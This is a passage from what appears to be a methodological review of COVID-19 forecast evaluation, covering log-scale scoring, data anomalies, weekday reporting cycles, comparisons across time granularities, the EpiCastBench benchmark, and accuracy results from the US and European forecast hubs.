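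The error on the log scale also measures how well a model predicted growth. If an epidemic grows exponentially at an average rate r, and the model predicted a rate r̂ from the same starting point, the log-scale error after time t is t × |r̂ − r|. On the ordinary scale, overestimating the growth rate produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a count stays at 1,000 for four weeks. A model that predicts growth at a rate of 0.2 per week forecasts 2,226 and is off by 1,226, while a model that predicts decline at the same rate forecasts 449 and is off by 551. Both have an error of 0.8 on the log scale.

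Bosse and colleagues tested the effect of the log scale on seven models from the European hub, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022. For a single forecast, the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Averages over many weeks and countries changed considerably because large countries and peaks no longer dominated them. The hub's ensemble stayed in first place. A case model called ILM-EKF improved because the log scale penalizes overshooting less. The hub's baseline did worse because its intervals often reached down to zero, which makes them very wide in relative terms. Relative WIS divides each model's score by the baseline's, so a worse baseline score makes every other model look better, and relative WIS values from the two scales cannot be compared.

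The log scale can't correct for a change in reporting between the forecast date and the outcome. Suppose a model correctly predicts 100,000 infections and assumes that a third of them will be reported, but the share drops to a tenth. The forecast is 33,333 reported cases and the actual count is 10,000. The log error is 1.20, more than six times the error of a forecast that is 20% too high. If the reported share instead falls gradually, by 5% a week, and the model doesn't allow for it, a four-week forecast that is right about infections will still be 23% too high for reported cases.

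The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every forecast and outcome. This makes little difference to counts above 5 and almost none above 50. But forecasting three deaths when one occurs gives the same error on the log scale, about 0.69, as forecasting 30,000 cases when 15,000 occur. The smaller the number added, the more weight small places get. When the team added only 0.001, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average.

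Poor reporting can make even a good model look worse on a log scale. In a small county with 300 infections, random variation is roughly 10% of the count if 100 cases are reported but 18% if only 30 are, so the same model has a higher expected log error.

Whether large outbreaks should count for more depends partly on the forecast's purpose. Hospital planners who have to find 5,000 beds care about the absolute error, while an official watching for the start of a wave cares about growth from a low level. Bosse and colleagues recommend using the log scale in addition to the ordinary score, which seems right. If the two scores rank two models differently, one model did better when counts were high and the other when they were low.

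Other adjustments solve less of the problem. White and colleagues divided each county's error by its usual hospital capacity. This makes large and small counties easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for changes in reporting over time, because each county's capacity figure stayed the same throughout.

### Outliers and negative counts

Changing the scale cannot fix a count that is plainly wrong, such as New York's negative number of deaths on April 19. No model should predict a negative count, a percentage error based on it is meaningless, and its logarithm is undefined.

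The Texas team deleted the day with a negative count from New York's data before training its model. Others smooth the series or spread a backlog over earlier weeks, but Chin and colleagues warn that the choice of smoothing method may affect the conclusions. They argue that no one can correct the New York data properly without information on individual deaths, and they left the source data unchanged.

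For the European hub, Sherratt and colleagues called a data point anomalous if any later release changed it by more than 5%, and they excluded forecasts for that week and the week after. Excluding the following week as well makes sense because a false jump, which models could not have predicted, also becomes an input to the next forecast.

Excluding anomalous data can remove many observations. In their study of the log scale, Bosse and colleagues dropped all observations that the European hub had marked as anomalies, along with any remaining negative values. This removed an average of about 12 of 92 weeks (13%) per country for cases and a similar share for deaths. If data problems were more common during surges, when health departments were overworked, the remaining weeks were easier to forecast than the pandemic as a whole. Two studies of the same hub can report different errors only because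 they excluded different weeks.

The 5% rule also misses most reporting drift. A country that gradually stops testing publishes counts that never need correcting, so the rule excludes none of its weeks. The rule does exclude weeks in which a model that anticipated revisions might have shown its advantage.

Removing extreme forecasts is harder to justify than removing faulty counts, because a hospital that received an extreme forecast would have had to deal with it. Bosse and colleagues excluded fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because these had too much influence on the averages. They did so to illustrate the effect of the log scale, and they say that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

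In very small California counties, a model sometimes had an error of exactly zero, so dividing one model's error by another's gave zero or infinity. White and colleagues left seven counties with a capacity of 25 beds or fewer out of their paired comparisons. The comparisons therefore don't show how the models performed in those counties, where an error of five patients could matter a great deal.

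Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing their rule for excluding weeks before they see any scores. They can also report the results with and without the excluded weeks, as Lopez and colleagues did for US cases.

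## Can daily, weekly and monthly forecasts be compared?

Suppose a health department reports 116 cases on each weekday and 60 on each weekend day, for a weekly total of 700. A forecaster predicts 100 cases every day. The forecast is 16 too low on each weekday and 40 too high on each weekend day, so its mean absolute error is (5 × 16 + 2 × 40) / 7, or about 22.9 cases a day. Yet the seven forecasts add up to 700, so the error in the weekly total is zero.

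Another forecaster knows the weekday pattern but expects 10% too many cases, and predicts 127.6 for each weekday and 66 for each weekend day.

| Forecast | Mean daily error | Weekly error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | 22.9 | 0 |
| Right weekday pattern, 10% too high | 10 | 70 |

A forecaster who knows how counts vary within the week can outscore one who knows their overall level when forecasts are scored daily, and weekly scoring can reverse that ranking. This can happen even if the counts are final and every forecast was made in real time.

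Daily overestimates and underestimates cancel in a weekly total, so the absolute weekly error is never larger than the sum of the seven absolute daily errors. An absolute weekly error of 70 therefore means that the mean absolute daily error was at least 10, but it could have been far higher.

### Why counts follow the working week

In *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) measured weekday effects in 200 countries. They divided each day's count by the average of the seven days centered on it. In the example above, this would give 1.16 and 0.6. Low weekend counts explained 36% of the variation in their data, and high Monday counts explained another 30%. Sudan made up most of its weekend shortfall on Mondays, while Japan made it up over the whole working week. In Israel, where the weekend is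 Friday and Saturday, the low counts fell on those days.

The weekly cycle in British death counts came from reporting, since deaths by date of report had a strong weekly cycle but deaths by the date on the death certificate had no detectable one. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* reports the same contrast between US deaths by report date and deaths in New York City and Los Angeles by the date of the event. The evidence that reporting causes the cycle is weaker for cases, because people may also be more likely to seek a test on certain days.

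No single correction for day-of-the-week effects works everywhere. *COVID-19 deaths on weekends* (Manzoor and Redelmeier, 2023) found that deaths in the World Health Organization's data were higher on weekends than on weekdays, possibly because national reports reached the database late. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found that health officials in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, were about 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely to report a test on a weekday as on a Sunday, but that deaths differed little by day. The ratio for tests also fell from 2.45–2.88 under strict restrictions to 1.72–2.24 under looser ones, so a model fitted to one phase could be wrong in the next.

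Some forecasting models account for differences in reporting across the week. The model in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters* has two reporting rates for cases, one for weekdays and one for weekends, and three for deaths. Its developers chose the groups of days based on the model's one-day-ahead errors. This is sensible if the target is tomorrow's published figure, but the added accuracy comes more from predicting reporting schedules than from predicting the spread of infection.

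Weekday effects also distort the baseline. In the example, a forecast that repeats Friday's count of 116 for the next seven days has a mean error of 16, and one that repeats Sunday's count of 60 has a mean error of 40. The constant forecast of 100 has a mean error of 22.9, which is 43% higher than the Friday baseline's error and 43% lower than the Sunday baseline's.

The US hub avoided this problem by using weekly counts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) explains that the hub's baseline reaches longer horizons by repeating the one-week step. A daily version, built from day-to-day changes, would treat the regular jumps of 56 cases on Saturdays and Mondays as random. The count in the example is always the same as seven days earlier, but the daily baseline's standard deviation after seven steps would be about 79 cases, which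 would make almost any model look good by comparison.

### Why daily quantiles do not add up

A forecaster can add seven daily means to get the mean of the weekly total. Adding daily medians gives only an approximate weekly median, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians when the distributions are skewed. For the outer quantiles, the result of adding daily values can be badly wrong.

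If a forecast gives 100 cases a day with a 95% interval from 80 to 120, adding the daily limits over seven days gives a weekly interval from 560 to 840. That interval is right only if the daily forecasts are sure to be all too high or all too low together. If the daily errors are independent, some cancel out, and the weekly total is less uncertain relative to its size than each daily count.

For normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation σ each day and the same correlation ρ between any two days, the standard deviation of the weekly total is

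σ × √(7 + 42ρ).

If the daily errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the weekly total is √7 × σ. Adding the daily limits amounts to using 7 × σ instead, which makes the weekly interval too wide by a factor of √7, or about 2.65.

| Correlation between daily errors | Correct 95% interval for the week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 647 to 753 |
| 0.5 | 594 to 806 |
| 1 | 560 to 840 |

The weighted interval score penalizes wide intervals, so a team with perfect daily forecasts could get a poor weekly score just because someone added up its daily quantiles. If the daily errors are independent and the outcome falls inside both intervals, the summed interval gets a score of 280, compared with 106 for the correct weekly interval.

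Daily errors are seldom independent, so dividing every summed interval by 2.65 would not solve the problem. A model that overestimates the growth rate will be too high on most days of the week, which makes its daily errors positively correlated. If a health department reports some of Monday's deaths on Tuesday, Monday's count will be too low and Tuesday's too high, which lowers the correlation.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that separate forecasts for each day do not determine the probabilities of quantities that depend on several days, such as weekly totals. Infinitely many joint distributions have the same daily distributions but imply different probabilities for these quantities.

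### What a team must supply instead

A team can supply sampled trajectories, which are simulated paths of the daily count over all the days ahead. If a model produces 1,000 paths, an evaluator can add up the seven days in each path, sort the weekly totals, and use roughly the 25th and 975th as the ends of the 95% interval. The paths already include any tendency for the model to be too high on several days in a row, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume a correlation between days.

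Forecast hubs can collect such paths as samples. Hubverse's *Model output*, part of the documentation for software many hubs use, explains that quantiles describe one target at a time, while samples can also record how targets depend on each other.

If a team submitted only quantiles for each week, someone else has to assume how the weeks are correlated to get a forecast of their total. In a worked example with influenza admissions, Hubverse estimates a full distribution from each week's quantiles, draws samples, and links them with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The copula assumes a correlation of 0.9 between one week and the next. If the uncertainty is the same every week, this makes the interval for a four-week total about 1.9 times as wide as it would be if the weeks were independent. A score for the four-week total would therefore depend partly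 on a correlation that the forecasting team didn't choose.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to forecast the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Each volunteer gave a separate distribution for each of six weeks. The team drew 1,000 values from each distribution, sorted them, and joined the lowest values into one path, the next lowest into another, and so on. This assumes that a volunteer whose forecast is too high in one week is too high in all of them. The team then drew straight lines between the weekly values to get daily values.

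The problem is becoming more common with foundation models for time series. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the early model Chronos produced trajectories, while its successor, Chronos-2, produces quantiles, which its developers found faster and more accurate. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, by Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, describes work on recovering realistic trajectories from such models. Until that is routine, daily Chronos-2 forecasts can be scored by day, but estimating their uncertainty for a whole week requires an added assumption about how the days are related.

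The same limitation affects forecasts of a peak. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) examines simulated curves of daily hospitalizations in Denmark. In 67% of the curves, the peak was above the 75th percentile for that day. A hospital that took the upper edge of the daily band as its likely maximum would have prepared for too few patients.

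### New cases and running totals

The same error is a much smaller percentage of a cumulative total than of a week's new cases. If a country has recorded 1,000,000 cases and a model predicts 15,000 more next week, but 10,000 occur, the error is 50% of the new cases and about 0.5% of the cumulative total of 1,010,000.

The absolute error is 5,000 in both cases, so new and cumulative counts give the same absolute error and WIS one week ahead. From the second week on, the scores can differ. If the model is 5,000 too high in the first week and 5,000 too low in the second, its cumulative forecast for the end of the second week is exactly right.

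*A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) uses only cumulative deaths from the US hub, "for simplicity". Cramer and colleagues scored weekly new deaths in their evaluation of the same hub. The choice matters little for one-week forecasts, but at longer horizons the two papers' scores measure different things.

*Using discrete wavelet transform for optimizing COVID-19 new cases and deaths prediction* (Sperandio Nascimento, Ortiz and colleagues, 2023) compares its forecasts of daily cases with earlier work on cumulative cases in ten Brazilian states. It describes these as two problems of different complexity, because running totals are smoother and less noisy. The earlier study's largest error, six days ahead, was 6.9% of the running total, which can be a large share of new cases. For example, if a state has had 100,000 cases and adds 2,000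 a day, its total after six days is 112,000. An error of 6.9% is then about 7,700 cases, or 64% of the new cases in those six days.

### How far ahead is "one week ahead"?

In the study of British volunteers, forecasters submitted on Mondays to the European hub, which counted weeks from Sunday to Saturday. The horizons labeled one to four weeks were therefore 5, 12, 19 and 26 days. By Monday night, a forecaster might already have had the reported counts for Sunday and Monday. In the example at the start of this section, those two days make up 176 of the week's 700 cases, so about a quarter of the total would already have been known.

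A one-week-ahead forecast in the US hub could be made 5 to 11 days before the end of the target week. Suppose two models both overestimate the daily growth rate by 0.02. Their forecasts for the last day of that week will be about 11% too high if made 5 days before and about 25% too high if made 11 days before. The model that forecasts later will look more accurate, even though both have the same error in the growth rate.

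In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared one-week-ahead forecasts of US deaths. The hub's archive had forecasts from 69 models, but some always forecast on different weekdays and were "not statistically comparable". Others started late, stopped early or missed many weeks. They kept six models, including the baseline and two ensembles. They wanted to demonstrate a statistical method and chose not to adjust the data, so an evaluation with another purpose could have kept more models.

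An evaluator can record each horizon in days and compare only forecasts with the same horizon. Giving forecasts with different horizons the same label does not make them comparable, because a forecaster who submits on Monday has seen data that a forecaster who submitted on the previous Wednesday had not.

Daily and weekly forecasts with the same end date are also hard to compare because the weekly forecast mostly covers nearer days. A daily forecast seven days ahead covers only day seven, while a weekly total ending that day covers days one to seven, which are four days away on average.

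### Smoothing with days that have not happened yet

Many researchers replace daily counts with a seven-day average, which removes most of the weekday effect. A trailing average uses the current day and the six before it, so a forecaster can calculate it the same day, but it lags behind recent changes. If cases grow by 5% a day, it is about 13% below the current level. A centered average uses the current day and three days on each side. It lags much less, but a forecaster has to wait three days to calculate it.

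Suppose a daily count has been 100 for a week, then rises to 200 tomorrow and stays there. Today's seven-day trailing average is 100, but today's seven-day centered average is (4 × 100 + 3 × 200) / 7, or about 143, because it includes the next three days. If a researcher smooths a whole series with a centered average and then tests a model on past dates, the model's input rises before the count does. Using archived vintages does not prevent this if the researcher combines them into one series before smoothing.

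Cleaning the data can cause the same leak. The method in *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (2021) finds outliers and spreads them over earlier days. This is safe in live use, when all the data predate the forecast. But if a researcher cleans the full series before a retrospective test, a backlog reported in June can add cases to the May data that a model uses to forecast early June.

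The outcome used to score a forecast can legitimately include days after the one being forecast, but including them changes the forecasting task. The same method sets its prediction intervals from its past errors, which it measures against a centered seven-day average. For a forecast one day ahead, that average runs from two days before the forecast date to four days after it, so three of its seven days are already known. For a forecast seven days ahead, it extends to ten days after the forecast date. Errors measured against this average can't be compared with errors measured against a single day's count.

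Sperandio Nascimento and colleagues guarded against one leak of this kind. Their models used wavelets, which split a series into slow and fast movements, and they calculated these by adding one day of data at a time. However, they divided each country's series into separate waves by applying a 13-day centered average four times in a row. This smoothing can draw on counts up to 24 days later, so a live forecaster would not have known the boundaries between waves. The effect on their errors was probably small, because the models received only four days of counts as input and were not told where a wave ended.

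Even a safe average requires choosing a window. In *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting*, Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2021) ran versions of their own model with 7-day and 14-day smoothing. The longer window removes more noise but may hide a new trend. Under their platform's rules, a change of window counts as a new method. This is a good rule because a team could otherwise pick the better window after seeing the results and report that version as the original model.

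### EpiCastBench: three granularities in one benchmark

Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, compare 15 models on 40 datasets of reported disease cases. Of these, 21 cover COVID-19, 19 with daily and two with weekly counts. The monthly datasets cover tuberculosis, dengue and chikungunya. The benchmark applies the same settings to all of them, but it defines the settings in numbers of observations or by frequency, so they cover very different lengths of time:

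| Setting | Daily data | Weekly data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 19 | 16 | 5 |
| Short-term forecast | 7 days | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| Medium-term forecast | 14 days | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Long-term forecast | 30 days | 12 weeks | 24 months |
| Input window (24 observations) | 24 days | 24 weeks | 24 months |

A "short-term" result can refer to one week of COVID-19 in Belgium or six months of tuberculosis in Japan. The two forecasts closest in length have different labels, because the 30-day daily forecast is called long-term and the 28-day weekly forecast is called short-term.

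What a model can learn from its input window also depends on whether the data are daily, weekly or monthly. A 24-day window contains three full weekday cycles but often only part of a wave. A 24-week window can contain a whole wave but has no weekday cycle, and a 24-month window covers two years of seasons. If a model does better on weekly than on daily data, the longer history may be the reason.

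To compare places of different size, the benchmark uses the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecast / mean absolute change from one observation to the next in the training data.

If one province has ten times as many cases as another but the same pattern, its errors and its usual changes are both ten times as large, so its MASE is the same. The MASE therefore allows comparison between provinces in the same dataset, but not between daily and weekly results, because daily errors are divided by the usual one-day change and weekly errors by the usual one-week change.

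In the example at the start of this section, the count jumps by 56 twice a week, so the average daily change is 16. Suppose weekly totals typically change by 70 from one week to the next, and the daily figure stays at about 16. The two forecasts then score as follows:

| Forecast | Daily MASE | Weekly MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | 1.43 | 0 |
| Right weekday pattern, 10% too high | 0.63 | 1 |

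The forecast that is 10% too high has a lower MASE on daily data than on weekly data only because weekday jumps enlarge the daily denominator. The denominator also stays the same at every horizon, so the benchmark divides the error of a 30-day forecast by a one-day change. A MASE above 1 at 30 days therefore does not mean that repeating the last value would have been more accurate.

Comparing MASE across frequencies can be very misleading, as the Canadian results show. Chronos-2 had a short-term MASE of 2.425 on the daily data, about 18 times its 0.134 on the weekly data. But the daily series ends in December 2020, during a growing wave, which made the test hard. Its training data come mostly from months with fewer cases, so the MASE denominator, which is calculated from those data, was small. The weekly series ends in May 2024, when reported cases were low, so the test was easy, and the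 huge weekly changes of the Omicron wave in its training data made the denominator large. Isolating the effect of granularity would require adding up one daily series into weeks and forecasting the same dates from both versions.

The Indian dataset seems to mix up new and cumulative counts. The DeepAR model had an average error of about 1.1 million cases per state and a symmetric percentage error of almost 200%, the maximum. It could reach that maximum only by predicting close to zero, so the actual values must have averaged about 1.1 million per state. For 31 states that would be 34 million new cases a day, which is impossible, so the series is almost certainly a running total. This would also explain why the TimesFM model had a percentage error of only 0.044% in India, compared with 26% in Brazil. MASE is less misleading for such a series because it divides the error by the average change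 from one day to the next, which in a running total is the number of new cases. TimesFM's MASE in India was 0.24, so its error was about a quarter of an average day's new cases.

The benchmark's baseline is also doubtful, so beating it is weak evidence of skill. Panja and colleagues describe their "Naive" model as repeating the last observation, yet it had the highest typical errors. In Belgium it was off by 291 cases a day, while Chronos-2 was off by fewer than 4. The Czech, Dutch and Swiss data show similar gaps. Repeating the latest count should work well when counts change this little, so the baseline may have used something closer to a long-run average.

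Comparing models on the same dataset and horizon avoids most of these problems because the errors have the same denominator. Panja and colleagues rank the models within each dataset and then average the ranks, which is better than averaging MASE values across frequencies. In short-term forecasts, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04 and TimesFM 2.43, well ahead of the next model at 5.66. This is reasonable evidence that the two did best under the benchmark's settings, although TimesFM was trained partly on real series, which might have included some of the test data. But the average combines forecasts of a week, a month and half a year, so it can't show which model is best for any one of them.

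### Rules for converting to a common granularity

An evaluator can usually convert forecasts to the longest period any of them uses, because adding up days requires fewer assumptions than splitting a week. The evaluator needs the forecasts themselves, since published average errors cannot be converted.

| Conversion | Method | What is lost or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily to weekly, single numbers | Add the seven days | Timing within the week; exact for means, approximate for medians |
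| Daily to weekly, trajectories | Add the days in each path, then take quantiles | Timing within the week |
| Daily to weekly, quantiles | Assume a dependence between days, then simulate paths | The weekly uncertainty partly reflects the assumption |
| Weekly to daily | Assume a weekday pattern and a trend within the week | The daily detail comes from the assumptions |
| Cumulative to new, first week | Subtract the last known total from each quantile | Nothing, unless that total is later revised |
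| Cumulative to new, later weeks | Subtract within each trajectory | Not possible from quantiles alone |

A forecast converted to a different time period must use the same start and end dates as the official count. A daily forecast made on Monday for a week ending on Saturday covers only Tuesday to Saturday. The evaluator has to add the counts for Sunday and Monday as they stood on the forecast date, because later versions would include information the forecaster did not have.

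Monthly forecasts are harder to compare because months do not consist of whole weeks. The simplest solution is to compare four-week blocks, which contain the same number of each weekday. If the official data exist only by calendar month, evaluators have to split weekly forecasts at the month's end, which again requires assuming a daily pattern.

Once the forecasts use the same time unit, the evaluator has to recalculate the outcomes, the baseline and any scaling in that unit. Dividing a weekly forecast's error by a daily baseline's error would mix time units again.

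Converting forecasts to longer periods hides turning points. Suppose weekly counts are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and a model predicts 2,000 every week. Its mean weekly error is 500, but its error for the four-week total is zero, although it missed both the rise and the fall. Its forecast for the third week was 1,000 too low, which would matter to a hospital planning staff for that week. Evaluators who convert forecasts to longer periods should therefore also report the original scores for models that share a shorter period.

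Longer reporting periods need not lose much information about growth, however. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) describes a model that simulates daily infections but is fitted only to weekly totals. On simulated influenza data, its estimates of the reproduction number were almost exactly the same as those from daily counts. Real data are messier, and the test concerned estimates rather than forecasts. But the result suggests that teams can keep using daily models when the official data are weekly, as US hospital data have been since May 2024, and add up the simulated days into weekly forecasts before submitting them.

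## What do live forecast hubs settle, and what do they leave open?

A forecast hub avoids most of the conversions described in the previous section, because every team forecasts the same quantities for the same weeks. Teams also have to submit before anyone knows the outcome. Hub records are therefore the best evidence of how accurate COVID-19 forecasts were when people needed them. They are much weaker evidence of which forecasting methods work, because each team chooses what to submit.

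### What a hub requires each week

The table lists the main steps in the US hub and the comparison problem that each step removes. Cramer and colleagues describe the hub in their paper on its dataset.

| Step | Rule in the US hub | Problem it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Common targets | Cases and deaths counted from Sunday to Saturday, for listed places | Errors for different quantities or periods |
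| Deadline | Submission by Monday to enter that week's ensemble, and within two days of the stated forecast date | Forecasts made with later data |
| Quantiles | Up to 23 fixed levels for deaths and admissions, seven for cases | Uncertainty expressed in ways that no common score can handle |
| Public archive | Time-stamped files, with old versions kept after a correction | Forecasts that vanish or change once the outcome is known |
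| Named data source | Johns Hopkins for cases and deaths, a federal database for admissions | Teams aiming at different counts |
| Later scoring | One score and one version of the counts for all teams | Errors that each team calculates in its own way |

Teams could use any data and any method. Automatic checks rejected files for errors such as a wrong date or an unlisted quantile, but never because a forecast looked implausible. The deadline also makes the 2025/26 live results for Google's system more convincing than its earlier retrospective ones.

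Each team had to name one primary model, and only primary models counted in evaluations. Without this rule, a team could submit ten equally good versions of a model and later advertise the one that happened to have the lowest error.

The hub still had to trust its teams to some extent. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of death forecasts, about 6% of submissions arrived or were changed more than 24 hours after the deadline. The teams said they had only fixed errors in their code and had used no later data. The hub stored no model code, so the evaluators could not easily check this.

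### Fixing the evaluation in advance

These rules apply to the forecasters, so an evaluator could still wait for the results and then choose the score, data source or baseline that gives the answer they prefer. Bracher and colleagues preregistered their study of Germany and Poland to rule this out. They deposited a protocol in a public registry on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts. The protocol set out the main data source, the score, a baseline and how to handle missing forecasts. It also named the main ensemble, which took the median of the teams' forecasts.

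The organizers ran three versions of the ensemble, and the best one depended on the target. The table gives their average weighted interval score (WIS) for Germany.

| Ensemble | Cases, one week ahead | Deaths, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median (named in advance) | 8,094 | 216 |
| Mean | 10,677 | 174 |
| Weighted by recent scores | 9,358 | 147 |

Without a protocol, the organizers could have presented the median as their method for cases and the weighted version as their method for deaths. Both would have looked successful, although no one could have known in October which version would suit which target.

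Bracher and colleagues made some decisions during the study and published each of them. They added two baselines that were more elaborate than the original, but neither consistently beat it. They also used their judgment to exclude some implausible forecasts from the ensembles. When they reran the ensembles with every available forecast, the scores changed little.

Preregistration prevents selective reporting, but the first part of the study covered only ten weeks, and Bracher and colleagues call conclusions from such a period "necessarily preliminary".

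### When teams miss different weeks

Hubs can't make volunteers submit forecasts every week or for every place. The US death evaluation included models with eligible forecasts for at least 47 of 79 weeks, so two models that barely qualified could have had as few as 15 weeks in common.

The German and Polish study gave a missing forecast the worst score of any competitor. The US and European evaluations instead used a pairwise form of relative WIS, which compares two models only on forecasts that both of them made. For models i and j, the score ratio is

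θ_ij = mean WIS of model i on the shared forecasts / mean WIS of model j on the shared forecasts.

Each model then gets the geometric mean of its ratios against all M models, including itself, for which the ratio is 1:

θ_i = (θ_i1 × θ_i2 × … × θ_iM)^(1/M).

The last step divides this by the baseline's value:

relative WIS of model i = θ_i / θ_baseline.

A geometric mean suits ratios because half the error and twice the error cancel out. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25. If every model has made every forecast, the result equals the simple relative WIS from the first section.

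Suppose there are two quiet weeks and two weeks in a surge. Model A forecasts all four, and model B skips the surge.

| Model | WIS in each quiet week | WIS in each surge week | Raw average | Pairwise relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 60 | 35 | 0.55 |
| B | 15 | – | 15 | 0.79 |

In the two weeks that both A and B forecast, B's error was 50% larger than A's, even though B's raw average error was less than half of A's.

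In the pairwise calculation, A's ratios are 10/15 = 0.67 against B and 35/60 = 0.58 against the baseline. Their geometric mean, including the ratio of 1 for A against itself, is 0.73. B's ratios are 1.5 against A and 15/20 = 0.75 against the baseline, and its geometric mean, calculated the same way, is 1.04. Dividing both means by the baseline's, 1.32, gives 0.55 for A and 0.79 for B, so A now ranks first.

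The method assumes that a model's results in the weeks it forecast are a fair guide to the weeks it missed. If Model B had scored 30 in each of the surge weeks it missed, its average would have been 22.5, the best of the three, while scores of 150 would have raised its average to 82.5, worse than the baseline's. Its relative WIS is 0.79 either way. The German and Polish rule would have given B the baseline's score of 100 for each missed week and an average of 57.5, barely better than the baseline's. That could be very unfair to a team that had not chosen to skip the hard weeks.

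Some evidence suggests that teams did not miss weeks at random. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to the European hub and found that, for deaths, models with worse recent scores were slightly more likely to be missing the following week.

A model's relative WIS also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Removing model A would change B's value from 0.79 to 0.75, although neither B nor the baseline has changed. A relative WIS comes with no margin of error. Sherratt and colleagues did not test whether differences between models in the European hub could be due to chance, because it is unclear how best to test this with many models. Errors tend to be similar in neighboring places and consecutive weeks, so even several hundred thousand forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

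### Deaths: most models beat the baseline

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the country as a whole. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks.

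| Model | Relative WIS | Share of outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

Of the 26 models other than the hub's own ensemble and baseline, 17 had a relative WIS below 1. Changing the inclusion thresholds or removing revised and outlying counts made little difference to the ranking.

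A good score did not guarantee reliable intervals. The University of Southern California's model (USC-SI_kJalpha) had 25% less error than the baseline, yet almost half of the outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. Another model, epiforecasts-ensemble1, had intervals that contained the outcome about as often as the baseline's did, but its average error was more than three times the baseline's, probably because of a few extreme forecasts.

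The ensemble had the best overall score, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. It did well because it was seldom far off. It ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its lead over UMass-MechBayes was small and has no margin of error, so it may not mean much. But a health department could have chosen the ensemble without having to pick UMass-MechBayes out of dozens of models in advance.

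The ensemble did worse when deaths changed quickly. Like most models, it predicted too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. In its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, 15 of the 26 other models beat it. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes.

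### Cases: most models did not

Lopez and colleagues evaluated roughly 9.7 million US case forecasts, about 97% of which were for counties. The results for states and territories come from roughly 280,000 forecasts.

Seven of 22 models beat the baseline at the state level, and eleven did for the country as a whole. The paper's abstract says that "most" case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which these counts do not support, while its discussion section says "few". Accuracy relative to the baseline was generally lower in small counties than in large ones, although local forecasts would be the most useful for local decisions.

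The intervals were also far too narrow. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the national, state and county levels, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any of these levels. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals even one week ahead.

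Even when cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams because its prediction intervals were wider. The teams' models often predicted the direction correctly but underestimated how fast cases would change, and their intervals were too narrow.

The forecasts failed most severely at the start of the Omicron wave. For the last ensemble forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts on December 22 because they were unreliable. It could act promptly because the hub had been scoring forecasts as results came in. Separate papers, each testing one model on one date, would not have shown the problem so clearly.

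Of the 28 death models, 24 used case data as an early signal of deaths. Routine health statistics contain no similar early signal of cases.

The most accurate case model, LNQ-ens1, illustrates the limits of the pairwise method. It outperformed the hub's ensemble by most measures, but it submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Pairwise scoring removes the advantage a model gets when its average includes fewer hard weeks, but it cannot show how LNQ-ens1 would have performed during Delta and Omicron, when most other models did badly.

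### Europe: a strong ensemble of mediocre forecasts

The European hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated 29 models and the hub's ensemble over 52 weeks, from March 2021 to March 2022. They calculated a separate relative WIS for each model, outcome, country and horizon. The median was 1.04 for the submitted models, so a typical model did slightly worse than assuming no change, and 0.71 for the ensemble. The ensemble beat 83% of the individual scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

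Cases and deaths differed here too. As the forecast horizon lengthened from one to four weeks, the median relative WIS of the ensemble, which combined all the models, rose from 0.62 to 0.90 for cases but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's case forecasts were thus only slightly better than using the latest count as the forecast.

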